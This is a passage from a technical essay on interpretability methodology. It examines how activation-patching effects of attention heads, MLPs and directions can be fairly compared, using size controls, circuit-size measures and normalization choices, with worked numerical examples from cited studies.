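However, the strongest effect in each group also depends on how many components the group has. If heads and MLPs drew their effects from the same distribution, the strongest component would be a head 89 percent of the time in Gemma (where 272 of 306 components are heads) and 97 percent of the time in Qwen (1,152 of 1,188). The near-tie in Qwen would therefore be expected if the typical MLP had a larger effect than the typical head.

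In Qwen, the top five MLPs account for 44 percent of the MLP total, while the top five heads account for 6 percent of the head total. If attention's effect is spread over many heads, comparing only the strongest few will miss most of it. The top-five sums also aren't joint effects, since nobody patched the five components together.

Averages have a different weakness. They depend on where one draws the boundaries between components. Suppose a researcher divides each of Gemma's MLPs into eight groups of neurons and the groups' effects add up to the original effect. The average effect then falls from 0.52 to 0.065, well below the average for heads, although neither the model nor the total effect has changed.

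Totals are therefore more useful than they look, but only if the effects are additive and keep their signs. If absolute values are summed instead, opposing effects no longer cancel, so dividing a layer more finely can raise its total but never lower it.

### A whole attention layer against the MLP of the same layer

A fairer comparison would patch a whole attention layer and, separately, the MLP of the same layer. Both patches replace one vector of the same length at each position. Because every layer has one of each, the two sets are the same size without any pooling. The attention score then measures the joint effect of all the layer's heads.

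Wu and colleagues made this comparison in a separate experiment with 16 pairs of prompts per model. These are the effects at the last prompt token, as fractions of the gap between the two tools' scores:

| Model and layer | Attention layer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 17 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, layer 23 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Gemma, layer 33 (last) | 0.04 | −0.24 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
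| Qwen, layer 35 (last) | 0.02 | −0.24 |

Comparing whole layers changes the conclusion for Qwen. Its strongest head and strongest MLP had practically equal effects, but in layer 24 the whole attention layer, with its 32 heads, has more than ten times the effect of the MLP. In the last layer of both models the MLP has the larger effect, though in the opposite direction, and in Gemma's first layer the MLP has the larger effect at the request's tokens. So even for one model and one task, neither attention nor the MLP has the larger effect in every case.

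Gemma's two strongest single heads are both in layer 17, yet that layer's attention output has only a quarter of the effect of layer 23's. One possible reason is that the single-head experiment measured one tool's score, while the layer-level experiment measured the difference between two tools' scores, which doesn't change if a head raises or lowers both equally.

Patching whole layers still gives attention a small advantage. In most models, the MLP's input includes its own layer's attention output, so attention's total effect includes whatever passes through that MLP, unless the researcher holds the MLP fixed. Models such as Pythia and GPT-J run the two in parallel, which avoids this problem.

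Few studies report results for attention layers and MLPs side by side. Senthil Kumar's study of built-in thinking does, and it found similar restoration rates for the two. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) also reports both, patching whole MLP and attention layers in a Llama and a Qwen model to see how a persona assigned in the prompt changes the model's answers. Patching early MLPs at the word that names the persona's identity also made certain later heads attend much less to that word. Some of the early MLPs' effect may therefore pass through attention, so even a fair comparison of layers doesn't fully separate the effects of MLPs and attention.

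### One MLP against eight heads

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) compared one MLP with individual heads and with all the heads together. The model is a transformer with two layers of four heads each. It takes 128 numbers computed from an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, and predicts whether the curve has finitely or infinitely many rational solutions.

Konda used direct logit attribution, which measures direct contributions rather than patching effects. Across 50 trained models, the average absolute contribution of the second layer's MLP was 7.5 times that of an individual head and 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP. All the heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits.

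The attention heads together can rank slightly ahead of the larger MLP, even though these figures seem to show that attention hardly matters. If an average head contributes 1, the eight heads contribute 8 in total, the second MLP 7.5 and the first MLP 2.3. The heads then supply 45 percent of the total and the second MLP 42 percent. Variance gives more weight to a single large contribution than to many small ones with the same total, because it depends on squares. If the contributions vary independently and in proportion to their size, the heads account for 11 percent of the variance and the second MLP for 81 percent.

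Patching would give a third result. The model predicts from a special token that starts with the same vector for every curve, so information about the curve can reach it only through attention. Patching all eight heads at that token would therefore restore its final vector to its clean value and give an effect of exactly 1, even though the heads contribute little to the answer directly.

### Random sets of the same size

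Patching a set of heads may have a large effect only because the set is large. Researchers can check this by patching random sets with the same number of heads.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used such a control. The models receive short sequences that follow a rule, such as repeating the first token in third place, and must complete a new one. Earlier work had found three groups of heads that carry out the task. Wessel copied these heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with fewer.

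With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B followed the rule 1 percent of the time. Patching 16 of its 208 heads raised this to 56 percent, while patching 16 random heads gave 0.5 percent. The control is more informative for prompts with one example:

| Model | Accuracy without a patch | Circuit heads patched | Random heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
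| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

Patching random sets of heads lowered Gemma's accuracy by 7.5 points and raised Llama's by 7. Patching the circuit in Llama raised accuracy by 35 points compared with the unpatched model, but by 28 compared with patching random sets.

This control is fairly easy to beat, because Wessel drew the random heads only from those that had shown no significant effect in an earlier patching test. It also doesn't match the heads by layer. Wu and colleagues found that summed effects increased towards the end of the network, so a set of late heads might beat a random set simply because its heads are late.

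In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared selected heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols, measured how the symbols' counts changed the model's preference between two answers, and looked for small sets of heads responsible for that change. When one symbol came first, silencing a single head removed 91 percent of the effect, compared with 2 percent for random heads in the same layer. When the order was reversed, they had to silence 12 heads to remove 66 percent, while matched random sets removed 4 percent.

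They also tested eight heads, chosen using only symbol prompts, on a task in ordinary English where the model had to judge which of two states had more reports supporting it. Silencing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while silencing matched random sets lowered it by 0.8 points.

Sets of unequal size can make a relationship between tasks look one-sided. Li and colleagues chose heads for each of two symbol orders and patched each set on prompts with the other order. They scored how closely this reproduced the effect of changing the counts, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement over leaving the model alone. The 12 heads chosen for the second order scored 0.958 on the first, while the single head chosen for the first order scored 0.129 on the second. When they repeated the tests with eight heads for each of four symbol orders, the scores for different pairs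 ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

A researcher can compare a group of heads with random sets of heads to see whether the group is unusual, and could do the same for MLPs. In Gemma, the strongest head in the tool-choice study has 24 times the average head's effect, while the strongest MLP has 4 times the average MLP's effect. These ratios measure how much each stands out among components of its own type. Determining which matters more would require deciding how many heads are equivalent to one MLP.

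### One measure of size for all circuits

Researchers face this problem when they compare circuits, the subsets of a model that they think carry out a task. One method may return whole heads and MLPs, another the connections between them, and a third individual neurons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, convert all of these into connections. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing connections. One dimension of a component's output counts as a proportional fraction of each connection. The size of a circuit $C$ is

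$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum covers every connection in the circuit from a component $u$ to a later one $v$. The fraction is the share of $u$'s output dimensions that the circuit includes. Dividing the sum by the number of connections in the whole model gives a percentage.

This puts every circuit on one axis, but it has odd consequences. If each head has three inputs, for its query, key and value, as is usual in this kind of work, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing connections and the MLP in that layer has 408, so they count as almost the same size, although the head works in 64 dimensions and the MLP has 3,072 neurons. A head in the last layer has only 2 outgoing connections, so a first-layer head of the same width counts as about 200 times as large.

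Mueller and colleagues score a circuit by keeping its members at their clean values and giving everything outside it corrupted values. This score, which they call faithfulness, is the denoising effect of the whole circuit, so it includes interactions among the members.

Larger circuits usually score higher on faithfulness, so Mueller and colleagues build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections, and plot faithfulness against size. One metric, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The other, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best and faithfulness above 1 also worsens the score.

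On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it scored connections and 0.38 when it scored components, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that circuits built from components do badly because each component adds so many connections to the circuit. A single whole component often exceeded the smallest size limits, so they had to score components one output dimension at a time.

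A CMD of 0.38 means that circuits with a fifth or more of the connections were also unfaithful, unless the faithfulness of the smaller circuits went far outside the range from 0 to 1. The size axis is linear, so sizes below 10 percent make up only a tenth of its length. A method that recovered nothing up to 10 percent and was perfect from 20 percent onwards would have a CMD of about 0.15. The linear axis also makes the benchmark fairly insensitive to differences among the small circuits that people can most easily interpret.

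The choice between the two metrics can reverse the ranking of component-based and connection-based methods. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, component scores based on integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method (1.87), while the best connection-based method had 1.05. The same component-based approach had a much worse CMD, at 0.33 against 0.09 for the best connection-based method. A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does gets a better CPR but a worse CMD.

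*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition whose organizers adopted this measure of size and the two metrics. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses them, to test circuits built from relevance-propagation scores.

### Inside the components that coarse methods keep

A circuit that keeps a whole MLP may need only part of it. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, searched for circuits at several levels at once: attention layers, MLPs, heads and single neurons. Each unit has an adjustable mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations:

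$$h = m\, h_{\text{clean}} + (1 - m)\, h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Training adjusts the masks so that the model keeps its original behaviour while as few units as possible stay clean. After training, every mask becomes 0 or 1. If an MLP's mask is 0, all of its neurons are pruned too.

Haider and colleagues compared their circuits with those from three methods that remove connections. These are the results for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small:

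| Method | MLPs removed | Heads removed | MLP neurons removed | Connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 0% | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% |
| DiscoGP | 0% | 59.0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Multi-granular pruning | 50.0% | 76.4% | 73.6% | 93.7% |

Multi-granular pruning gives the smallest of the four circuits when size is counted in components or neurons, but the largest when it is counted in connections. The conversion rules exaggerate both results, because an MLP in a connection-based circuit counts as kept if even one of its connections survives, while the last row assumes that all remaining components are fully connected to each other.

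A method that treats MLPs as indivisible can overstate the size of a circuit, because it counts every neuron in the surviving MLPs. In the John-and-Mary circuit, the six surviving MLPs keep 53 percent of their neurons. On a task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, three MLPs survive and keep 36 percent. On the later-year task, six survive and keep 18 percent.

Haider and colleagues say that many of the neurons that coarse methods retain are unnecessary. But a pruned neuron still runs with its corrupted value, so the experiment shows only that the neuron's clean value is unnecessary.

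The choice of units also affects whether a circuit seems to consist mostly of heads or MLPs. Haider and colleagues conclude that MLPs dominate the John-and-Mary task. Their circuit has 34 heads and only 6 MLPs, but it includes 9,735 MLP neurons and 1,421 head dimensions. It also keeps half of the model's MLPs and about a quarter of its heads.

The training penalty also affects this balance. Haider and colleagues scale it so that each level of granularity counts equally. Removing one of the 12 MLPs should then reduce the penalty about as much as removing 12 of the 144 heads or 3,072 of the 36,864 MLP neurons. In the benchmark's measure, an MLP is about as large as one head in the same layer, and neither ratio is derived from the model's behavior.

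A unit's absence from the pruned circuit also doesn't show that it is unimportant. The John-and-Mary circuit keeps no heads in layer 8, yet noising that layer's head 8.6 did more damage than noising any other head in the experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Other heads with the same role, such as those in layer 7, may be enough once training has adjusted the rest of the circuit. The pruned circuit got the name right in 95.8 percent of cases, about as often as the Edge Pruning circuit (95.2 percent), but its full next-token distribution diverged more from the original model's (0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning). The pruned circuit is therefore smaller partly because it is less faithful to the original model.

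## Dividing an effect by the size of the change

Patching the residual stream usually changes the model's activations far more than patching one head. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each effect by the size of the change that caused it. They measure that size in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine which unit ranks first.

### The clean-corrupted gap

The patching effect is already divided by the clean-corrupted gap, which makes tasks comparable. A patch that restores 2 logits of a 4-logit gap and one that restores 5 logits of a 10-logit gap both score 0.5. But for a single pair of prompts, every unit's effect is divided by the same gap, so the division can't change the units' order or correct for their size.

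When a researcher averages over several pairs, the ranking of components can depend on whether they divide before or after averaging. Suppose the gap is 10 logits for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Head A restores 5 logits on the first pair and 0 on the second, and head B restores 1 and 0.4. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.25 for A and 0.45 for B. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 0.48 for A and 0.13 for B. *Whose Effect Is It?* uses the second method, which gives less weight to pairs with a small gap.

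### Effect per unit of length

The length of an activation change is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Here is an invented example with three units:

| Unit | Effect | Length of the change | Effect per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.0 | 50 | 0.02 |
| MLP | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Head | 0.3 | 5 | 0.06 |

Dividing by length reverses the order. If the change $\Delta$ is small enough for the rest of the model to be roughly linear, the effect is $w \cdot \Delta$, where $w$ is the gradient of the output metric. With $\theta$ for the angle between the two,

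$$\frac{\text{effect}}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} = \lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$$

The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the activation, and the second is how closely the change aligns with the gradient. Neither depends on how far the activation moved. If the three units write to the same point in the stream, they share a gradient, and their scores differ only because of the angle between each change and that gradient. The stream then scores lowest because much of its change does not affect the answer, even though patching it restores the whole gap.

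A component can therefore rank high without contributing much. A second head with an effect of 0.01 and a change of length 0.1 would score 0.1, higher than all three units in the table, even though it would restore only 1 percent of the gap.

For a patch along a single direction $v$, the effect is $(v \cdot w)(v \cdot \Delta)$ and the size of the change is $|v \cdot \Delta|$. Dividing the effect by the size leaves only the sensitivity $v \cdot w$, apart from its sign. In the earlier toy network, the output is twice as sensitive to the dormant unit as to the unit that carries the signal, so even a tiny change in the dormant unit would give it twice the other unit's score.

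For larger changes, the ratio no longer measures sensitivity alone. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives and $\hat{\Delta}$ for the change rescaled to length 1,

$$\frac{\text{effect}}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} \approx \lVert w \rVert \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \Delta \rVert\, \hat{\Delta}^{\top} H \hat{\Delta}$$

so the score depends on length again. Zhang and Wang predicted that the curvature term would matter greatly on the John-and-Mary task in Pythia-410M but little on the same task in GPT-2. The same division would then have a different meaning in the two models.

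The length of the change also depends on where the software records the activation. A head computes 64 numbers and multiplies them by an output matrix before adding the result to the stream. Doubling the weights that produce the 64 numbers and halving the output matrix would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but it would double the length measured on those numbers and halve the head's score. Measuring the change in what the head adds to the stream avoids this problem.

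Finally, dividing by length doesn't treat large and small units alike. Suppose a change of length 50 has an effect of 1, and it is split into 100 parts of equal length, each with an effect of 0.01. If the parts all point the same way, each has length 0.5, and the score stays at 0.02. If they are at right angles to each other, each has length 5, and the score falls to 0.002. Dividing by the squared length would keep the score at its original value in the second case but raise it a hundredfold in the first, and no other power of the length works for both.

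### Direction patches in the tool-choice study

Wu and colleagues compared directions of different lengths in five models. For each pair of requests that need different tools, they took the difference between the residual states at the last prompt token. They split this difference into a part along a "steering direction", computed from other requests for the same two tools, and a remainder at right angles to that direction. They patched in the full difference, each part alone, and a random direction with the same length as the steering part. They left out pairs with a gap of less than 1 logit.

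At the 29 layers where the full patch recovered at least 20 percent of the gap, the steering part had 30 to 84 percent of the full patch's effect and the remainder had 17 to 49 percent. The random direction never moved the result by more than 8.8 percent of the gap. Wu and colleagues selected the layers by the size of the full patch's effect, so these ranges describe only layers where that patch works.

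The steering part made up 46 to 86 percent of the full difference's length. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues divided each part's effect by its share of the length. The steering part then scored higher than the remainder at all 29 layers. The margin was at least 50 percent at 23 layers but less than 10 percent at two.

Two layers show how much depends on the divisor. The scores in the last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

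| Model and layer | Part | Share of the gap recovered | Share of the length | Effect per share of length | Effect per share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 16 | Steering direction | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 16 | Remainder | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 12B, last layer | Steering direction | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B, last layer | Remainder | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.15 |

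In the smaller model, the remainder has the larger effect, but the steering direction has the larger effect per unit length. In the last layer of the larger model, the steering direction has the larger effect both before and after dividing by length, but the remainder has the larger effect when the divisor is squared length.

A good argument for using the squared length here is that the squared lengths of two parts at right angles add up to that of the whole, as do their effects if the model is roughly linear, while the lengths themselves add up to more than the whole. Measured by squared length, the steering direction in the last layer of Gemma 3 12B holds 74 percent of the change but supplies only 70 percent of the effect. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the direction contributes disproportionately is therefore sound at most of these layers, but at this one it depends on which divisor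 is used.

### Share of the whole patch's effect

The figure of 30 to 84 percent is already normalized, because it divides the effect of patching part of an activation by the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* recommends using the whole patch as the reference for every direction learned by training. In a roughly linear model, a share above 100 percent means that the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. The paper cites a published sentiment direction that scored 109.8 percent when patched at every position of a layer, where the whole patch scores 100 percent.

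The ratio becomes useless when the whole patch has almost no effect. For example, the ratio would be nearly 10 at the verb of the film review discussed earlier. The paper therefore reports the difference between the two effects, which it calls the excess.

Patching a whole region can also have little effect because the region matters only in combination with another. The paper therefore patches each region both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and uses the larger of the region's two effects. This makes it harder to dismiss a direction just because patching its region alone has little effect.

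### Random changes of the same length

Patching in a random change of the same length tests whether the content of a patch matters or whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) uses this control in a study of how models represent the expertise of the person they are talking to. The experimenters patched this information in at one layer and measured the effect on a classifier that takes the last layer's activations as input. A patch in an early layer might have no effect on the classifier because disturbances of any kind fade before the last layer, and the random patch tests for this.

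Random changes are a weak baseline because, in a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 2,500 dimensions this is 0.02, so a change with a cosine of only 0.2 has ten times the effect of a typical random change of the same size.

For the same reason, the random effect is a poor divisor. Dividing by its typical size gives $\sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta$, which favours units with more dimensions. If a head's change has a cosine of 0.5 in 64 dimensions and an MLP's has a cosine of 0.2 in 768, the head scores 4.0 and the MLP 5.5, even though the head's change is more closely aligned with the direction that matters.

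*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests contrastive activation addition, which steers a model by adding the average difference between its activations on contrasting examples. The study compares the real directions with random directions of equal length, then adds two more demanding controls. One is a direction computed from the same examples with shuffled labels. The other is a direction scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The real directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. This is good evidence that the content of the direction matters, though the paper notes that other directions might represent the same behaviour.

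Matching two real patches is harder. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) patched groups of sparse-autoencoder features involved in grammatical agreement. Different algorithms assign different strengths to the same features, so the researchers built one patch from the standard strengths and another from refitted ones. They rescaled the second patch to match the first and measured how much the two patches' effects still differed.

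On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, matching the total length left an average difference of 0.181 logits, while matching the KL divergence of the model's output left a difference of 0.021 logits. The standard patch had switched the model's preferred answer in 175 cases. The switch no longer occurred in 11 of those cases when total length was matched, but it still occurred in all of them when KL divergence was matched.

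On 24 inputs about gender agreement in a Gemma model, matching the two patches' lengths separately at each token left the smallest difference, 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 after matching the KL divergence and 0.085 after matching the total length. The patches pointed in almost the same direction but distributed their length differently over the tokens. When a patch covers several positions, "equal length" can therefore mean equal total length or equal length at each token.

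Matching the output can also remove the difference that a ranking is meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues built patches with the standard length at every token but a deliberately different direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects of these patches differed from the standard patch's by 0.752 logits on average. Rescaling them to match the KL divergence reduced the average difference to 0.028 logits. The KL divergence depends partly on the probabilities of the two answers, so matching it partly matches the effect itself. They therefore use matching to check for remaining disagreement, not to judge which patch is better.

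### Effect per dimension or per parameter

Dividing by the number of dimensions seems more straightforward, but a component's dimensions can be counted in more than one way. A head's output has as many dimensions as the residual stream, but it can vary in only as many independent directions as the head's internal dimension. For an MLP, the count could be the number of output dimensions or the number of neurons.

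Suppose a head in GPT-2 small has an effect of 0.3 and an MLP has an effect of 0.4:

| Divisor | Head | MLP | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers written to the stream | 768 | 768 | MLP, by a factor of 1.3 |
| Independent directions of the output | 64 | 768 | Head, by a factor of 9 |
| Internal units | 64 | 3,072 | Head, by a factor of 36 |
| Parameters, without biases | 196,608 | 4,718,592 | Head, by a factor of 18 |

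The model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The choice is even harder for the residual stream because it has no parameters of its own. Counting the parameters of all earlier layers would make its score fall with depth, even though patching all positions at once always has an effect of 1.

Size is a more natural divisor when parameters are a cost. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster, is such a case. Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, rank heads and MLP neurons in a single list. For a head of dimension $d_h$ in a model of width $d$, they count

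$$\text{head} = 4\, d_h\, d, \qquad \text{neuron} = 3\, d$$

parameters, so a head costs as much as $4d_h/3$ neurons. In LLaMA-2-7B, where $d_h$ is 128, this is about 171 neurons. A whole MLP there has 11,008 neurons and costs as much as 64 heads, or two complete attention layers.

Kara laouar and colleagues use this parameter count to work out how far down the list to cut to reach a given model size, but they don't divide importance by it. The count assumes that each head has its own query, key, value and output weights. In Mistral-7B, which they also prune, four heads share each set of key and value weights, so removing one head removes fewer parameters than the count implies.

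### Standard scores

A standard score measures how many standard deviations a component lies from the average of its kind:

$$z_i = \frac{E_i - \text{mean}(E)}{\text{SD}(E)}$$

To avoid judging plots by eye, Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. On the John-and-Mary task, with swapped names and effects measured in probability, this rule detected 6 of the 13 heads in the circuit's main classes and none outside the known circuit. It found three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

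A component with a high standard score has an unusual effect for its type, but that effect may still be small. Suppose a model's heads have an average effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its MLPs have an average effect of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A head with an effect of 0.1 then scores 5, while an MLP with an effect of 0.4 scores 2.

The number of components also limits the scores. Among $n$ components, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so the highest possible score is about 12 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads but only 3.3 for its 12 MLPs. The two-standard-deviation rule can never detect more than a quarter of the components. If all 12 MLPs had an effect of 0.5, it would detect none of them.

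Pruning methods often standardize scores within each layer. In its section on pruning, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) estimated each head's importance from the output's sensitivity to switching the head off, then divided each score by the length of its layer's vector of scores. If each layer had two heads, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 in one layer would become the same values as scores of 0.006 and 0.008 in another.

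An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, standardize pruning scores separately by layer and by module because the raw scores differ greatly in size. They acknowledge that the standardized scores reflect relative rather than absolute variation. Standardizing keeps a pruning method from emptying whole layers just because their scores are on a smaller scale, but it also removes from the scores any real difference in importance between layers.

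Standardizing doesn't make head and neuron scores comparable either. *TriSP* uses each neuron's own standard score, but averages the standard scores of a head's channels (128 per head in LLaMA-2-7B). If those channels varied independently, head scores would have a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with about 1 for neurons. Nearly all the extreme scores, high and low, would then come from neurons. Channels of the same head are probably correlated, which would reduce this difference but not remove it.

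### Relative importance

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, divide by the combined effect of all MLPs. They patched single MLP outputs between arithmetic questions with different numbers. Let $r$ be the answer to the question that supplies the patch and $r'$ the answer to the question that receives it. With $P$ for the probability before the patch and $P^*$ for the probability after it, the effect of an MLP $m$ is

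$$\text{IE}(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

The relative importance of a group $G$ is its share of the total over all MLPs and token positions:

$$\text{RI}(G) = \frac{\sum_{m \in G} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}{\sum_{\text{all } m} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}$$

In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token had a relative importance of 40.2 percent on arithmetic, 8.7 percent when the model only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2 percent on factual questions. The comparison is fair because it uses the same group of MLPs for every task. It supports Stolfo and colleagues' claim that these MLPs have a special role in arithmetic.

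A further comparison is less clear. When the two questions had different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the share fell to 4.4 percent. The researchers conclude that these MLPs handle the result of the calculation, not the numbers that go into it. But if $r$ and $r'$ are the same, the formula for the effect reduces to

$$\text{IE}(m) = \frac{\big(P^*(r) - P(r)\big)^2}{2\, P(r)\, P^*(r)}$$

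The effect now grows with the square of the change in probability, so an MLP that causes half the change gets about a quarter of the score. Unless the researchers used a different formula for this condition, squaring could explain part of the fall from 40.2 to 4.4 percent. It can't explain all of the evidence, because the largest effects at the last token also moved to different layers.

Because of the logarithm, one MLP with an effect of 100 contributes 4.6 to the sum, while 100 MLPs with an effect of 1 each contribute 69 in total. This raises the shares of groups with many moderate effects relative to groups with a few very large ones. The measure also can't compare MLPs with attention, because the denominator includes only MLPs. Even if attention layers were added, a signal that passes through several components would still be counted more than once.

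### Which comparisons each method allows

| Method | Question it answers | Valid comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the clean-corrupted gap | What fraction of the gap does the patch restore? | The same unit on different tasks |
| Divide by the length of the change | How strongly does the output respond to each unit of change? | Small changes at the same point in the stream |
| Divide by the share of squared length | Does a part have more effect than its share of the change? | Parts of one activation at right angles to each other |
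| Divide by the whole patch's effect | How much of the activation's effect does the part reproduce? | Parts of one activation, if the whole has a clear effect |
| Compare with a random change of equal length | Would any disturbance of this size do the same? | A patch and its own control |
| Match the KL divergence of the output | Do two patches that disturb the output equally favour the same answer? | Two versions of the same patch |
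| Divide by dimensions or parameters | How much effect does each unit of size or cost provide? | Components of the same type, or candidates for pruning |
| Standard score | How unusual is the component among its kind? | Components in the group that supplied the mean and standard deviation |
| Relative importance | What share of all MLP effects belongs to this group? | The same group of MLPs on different tasks |
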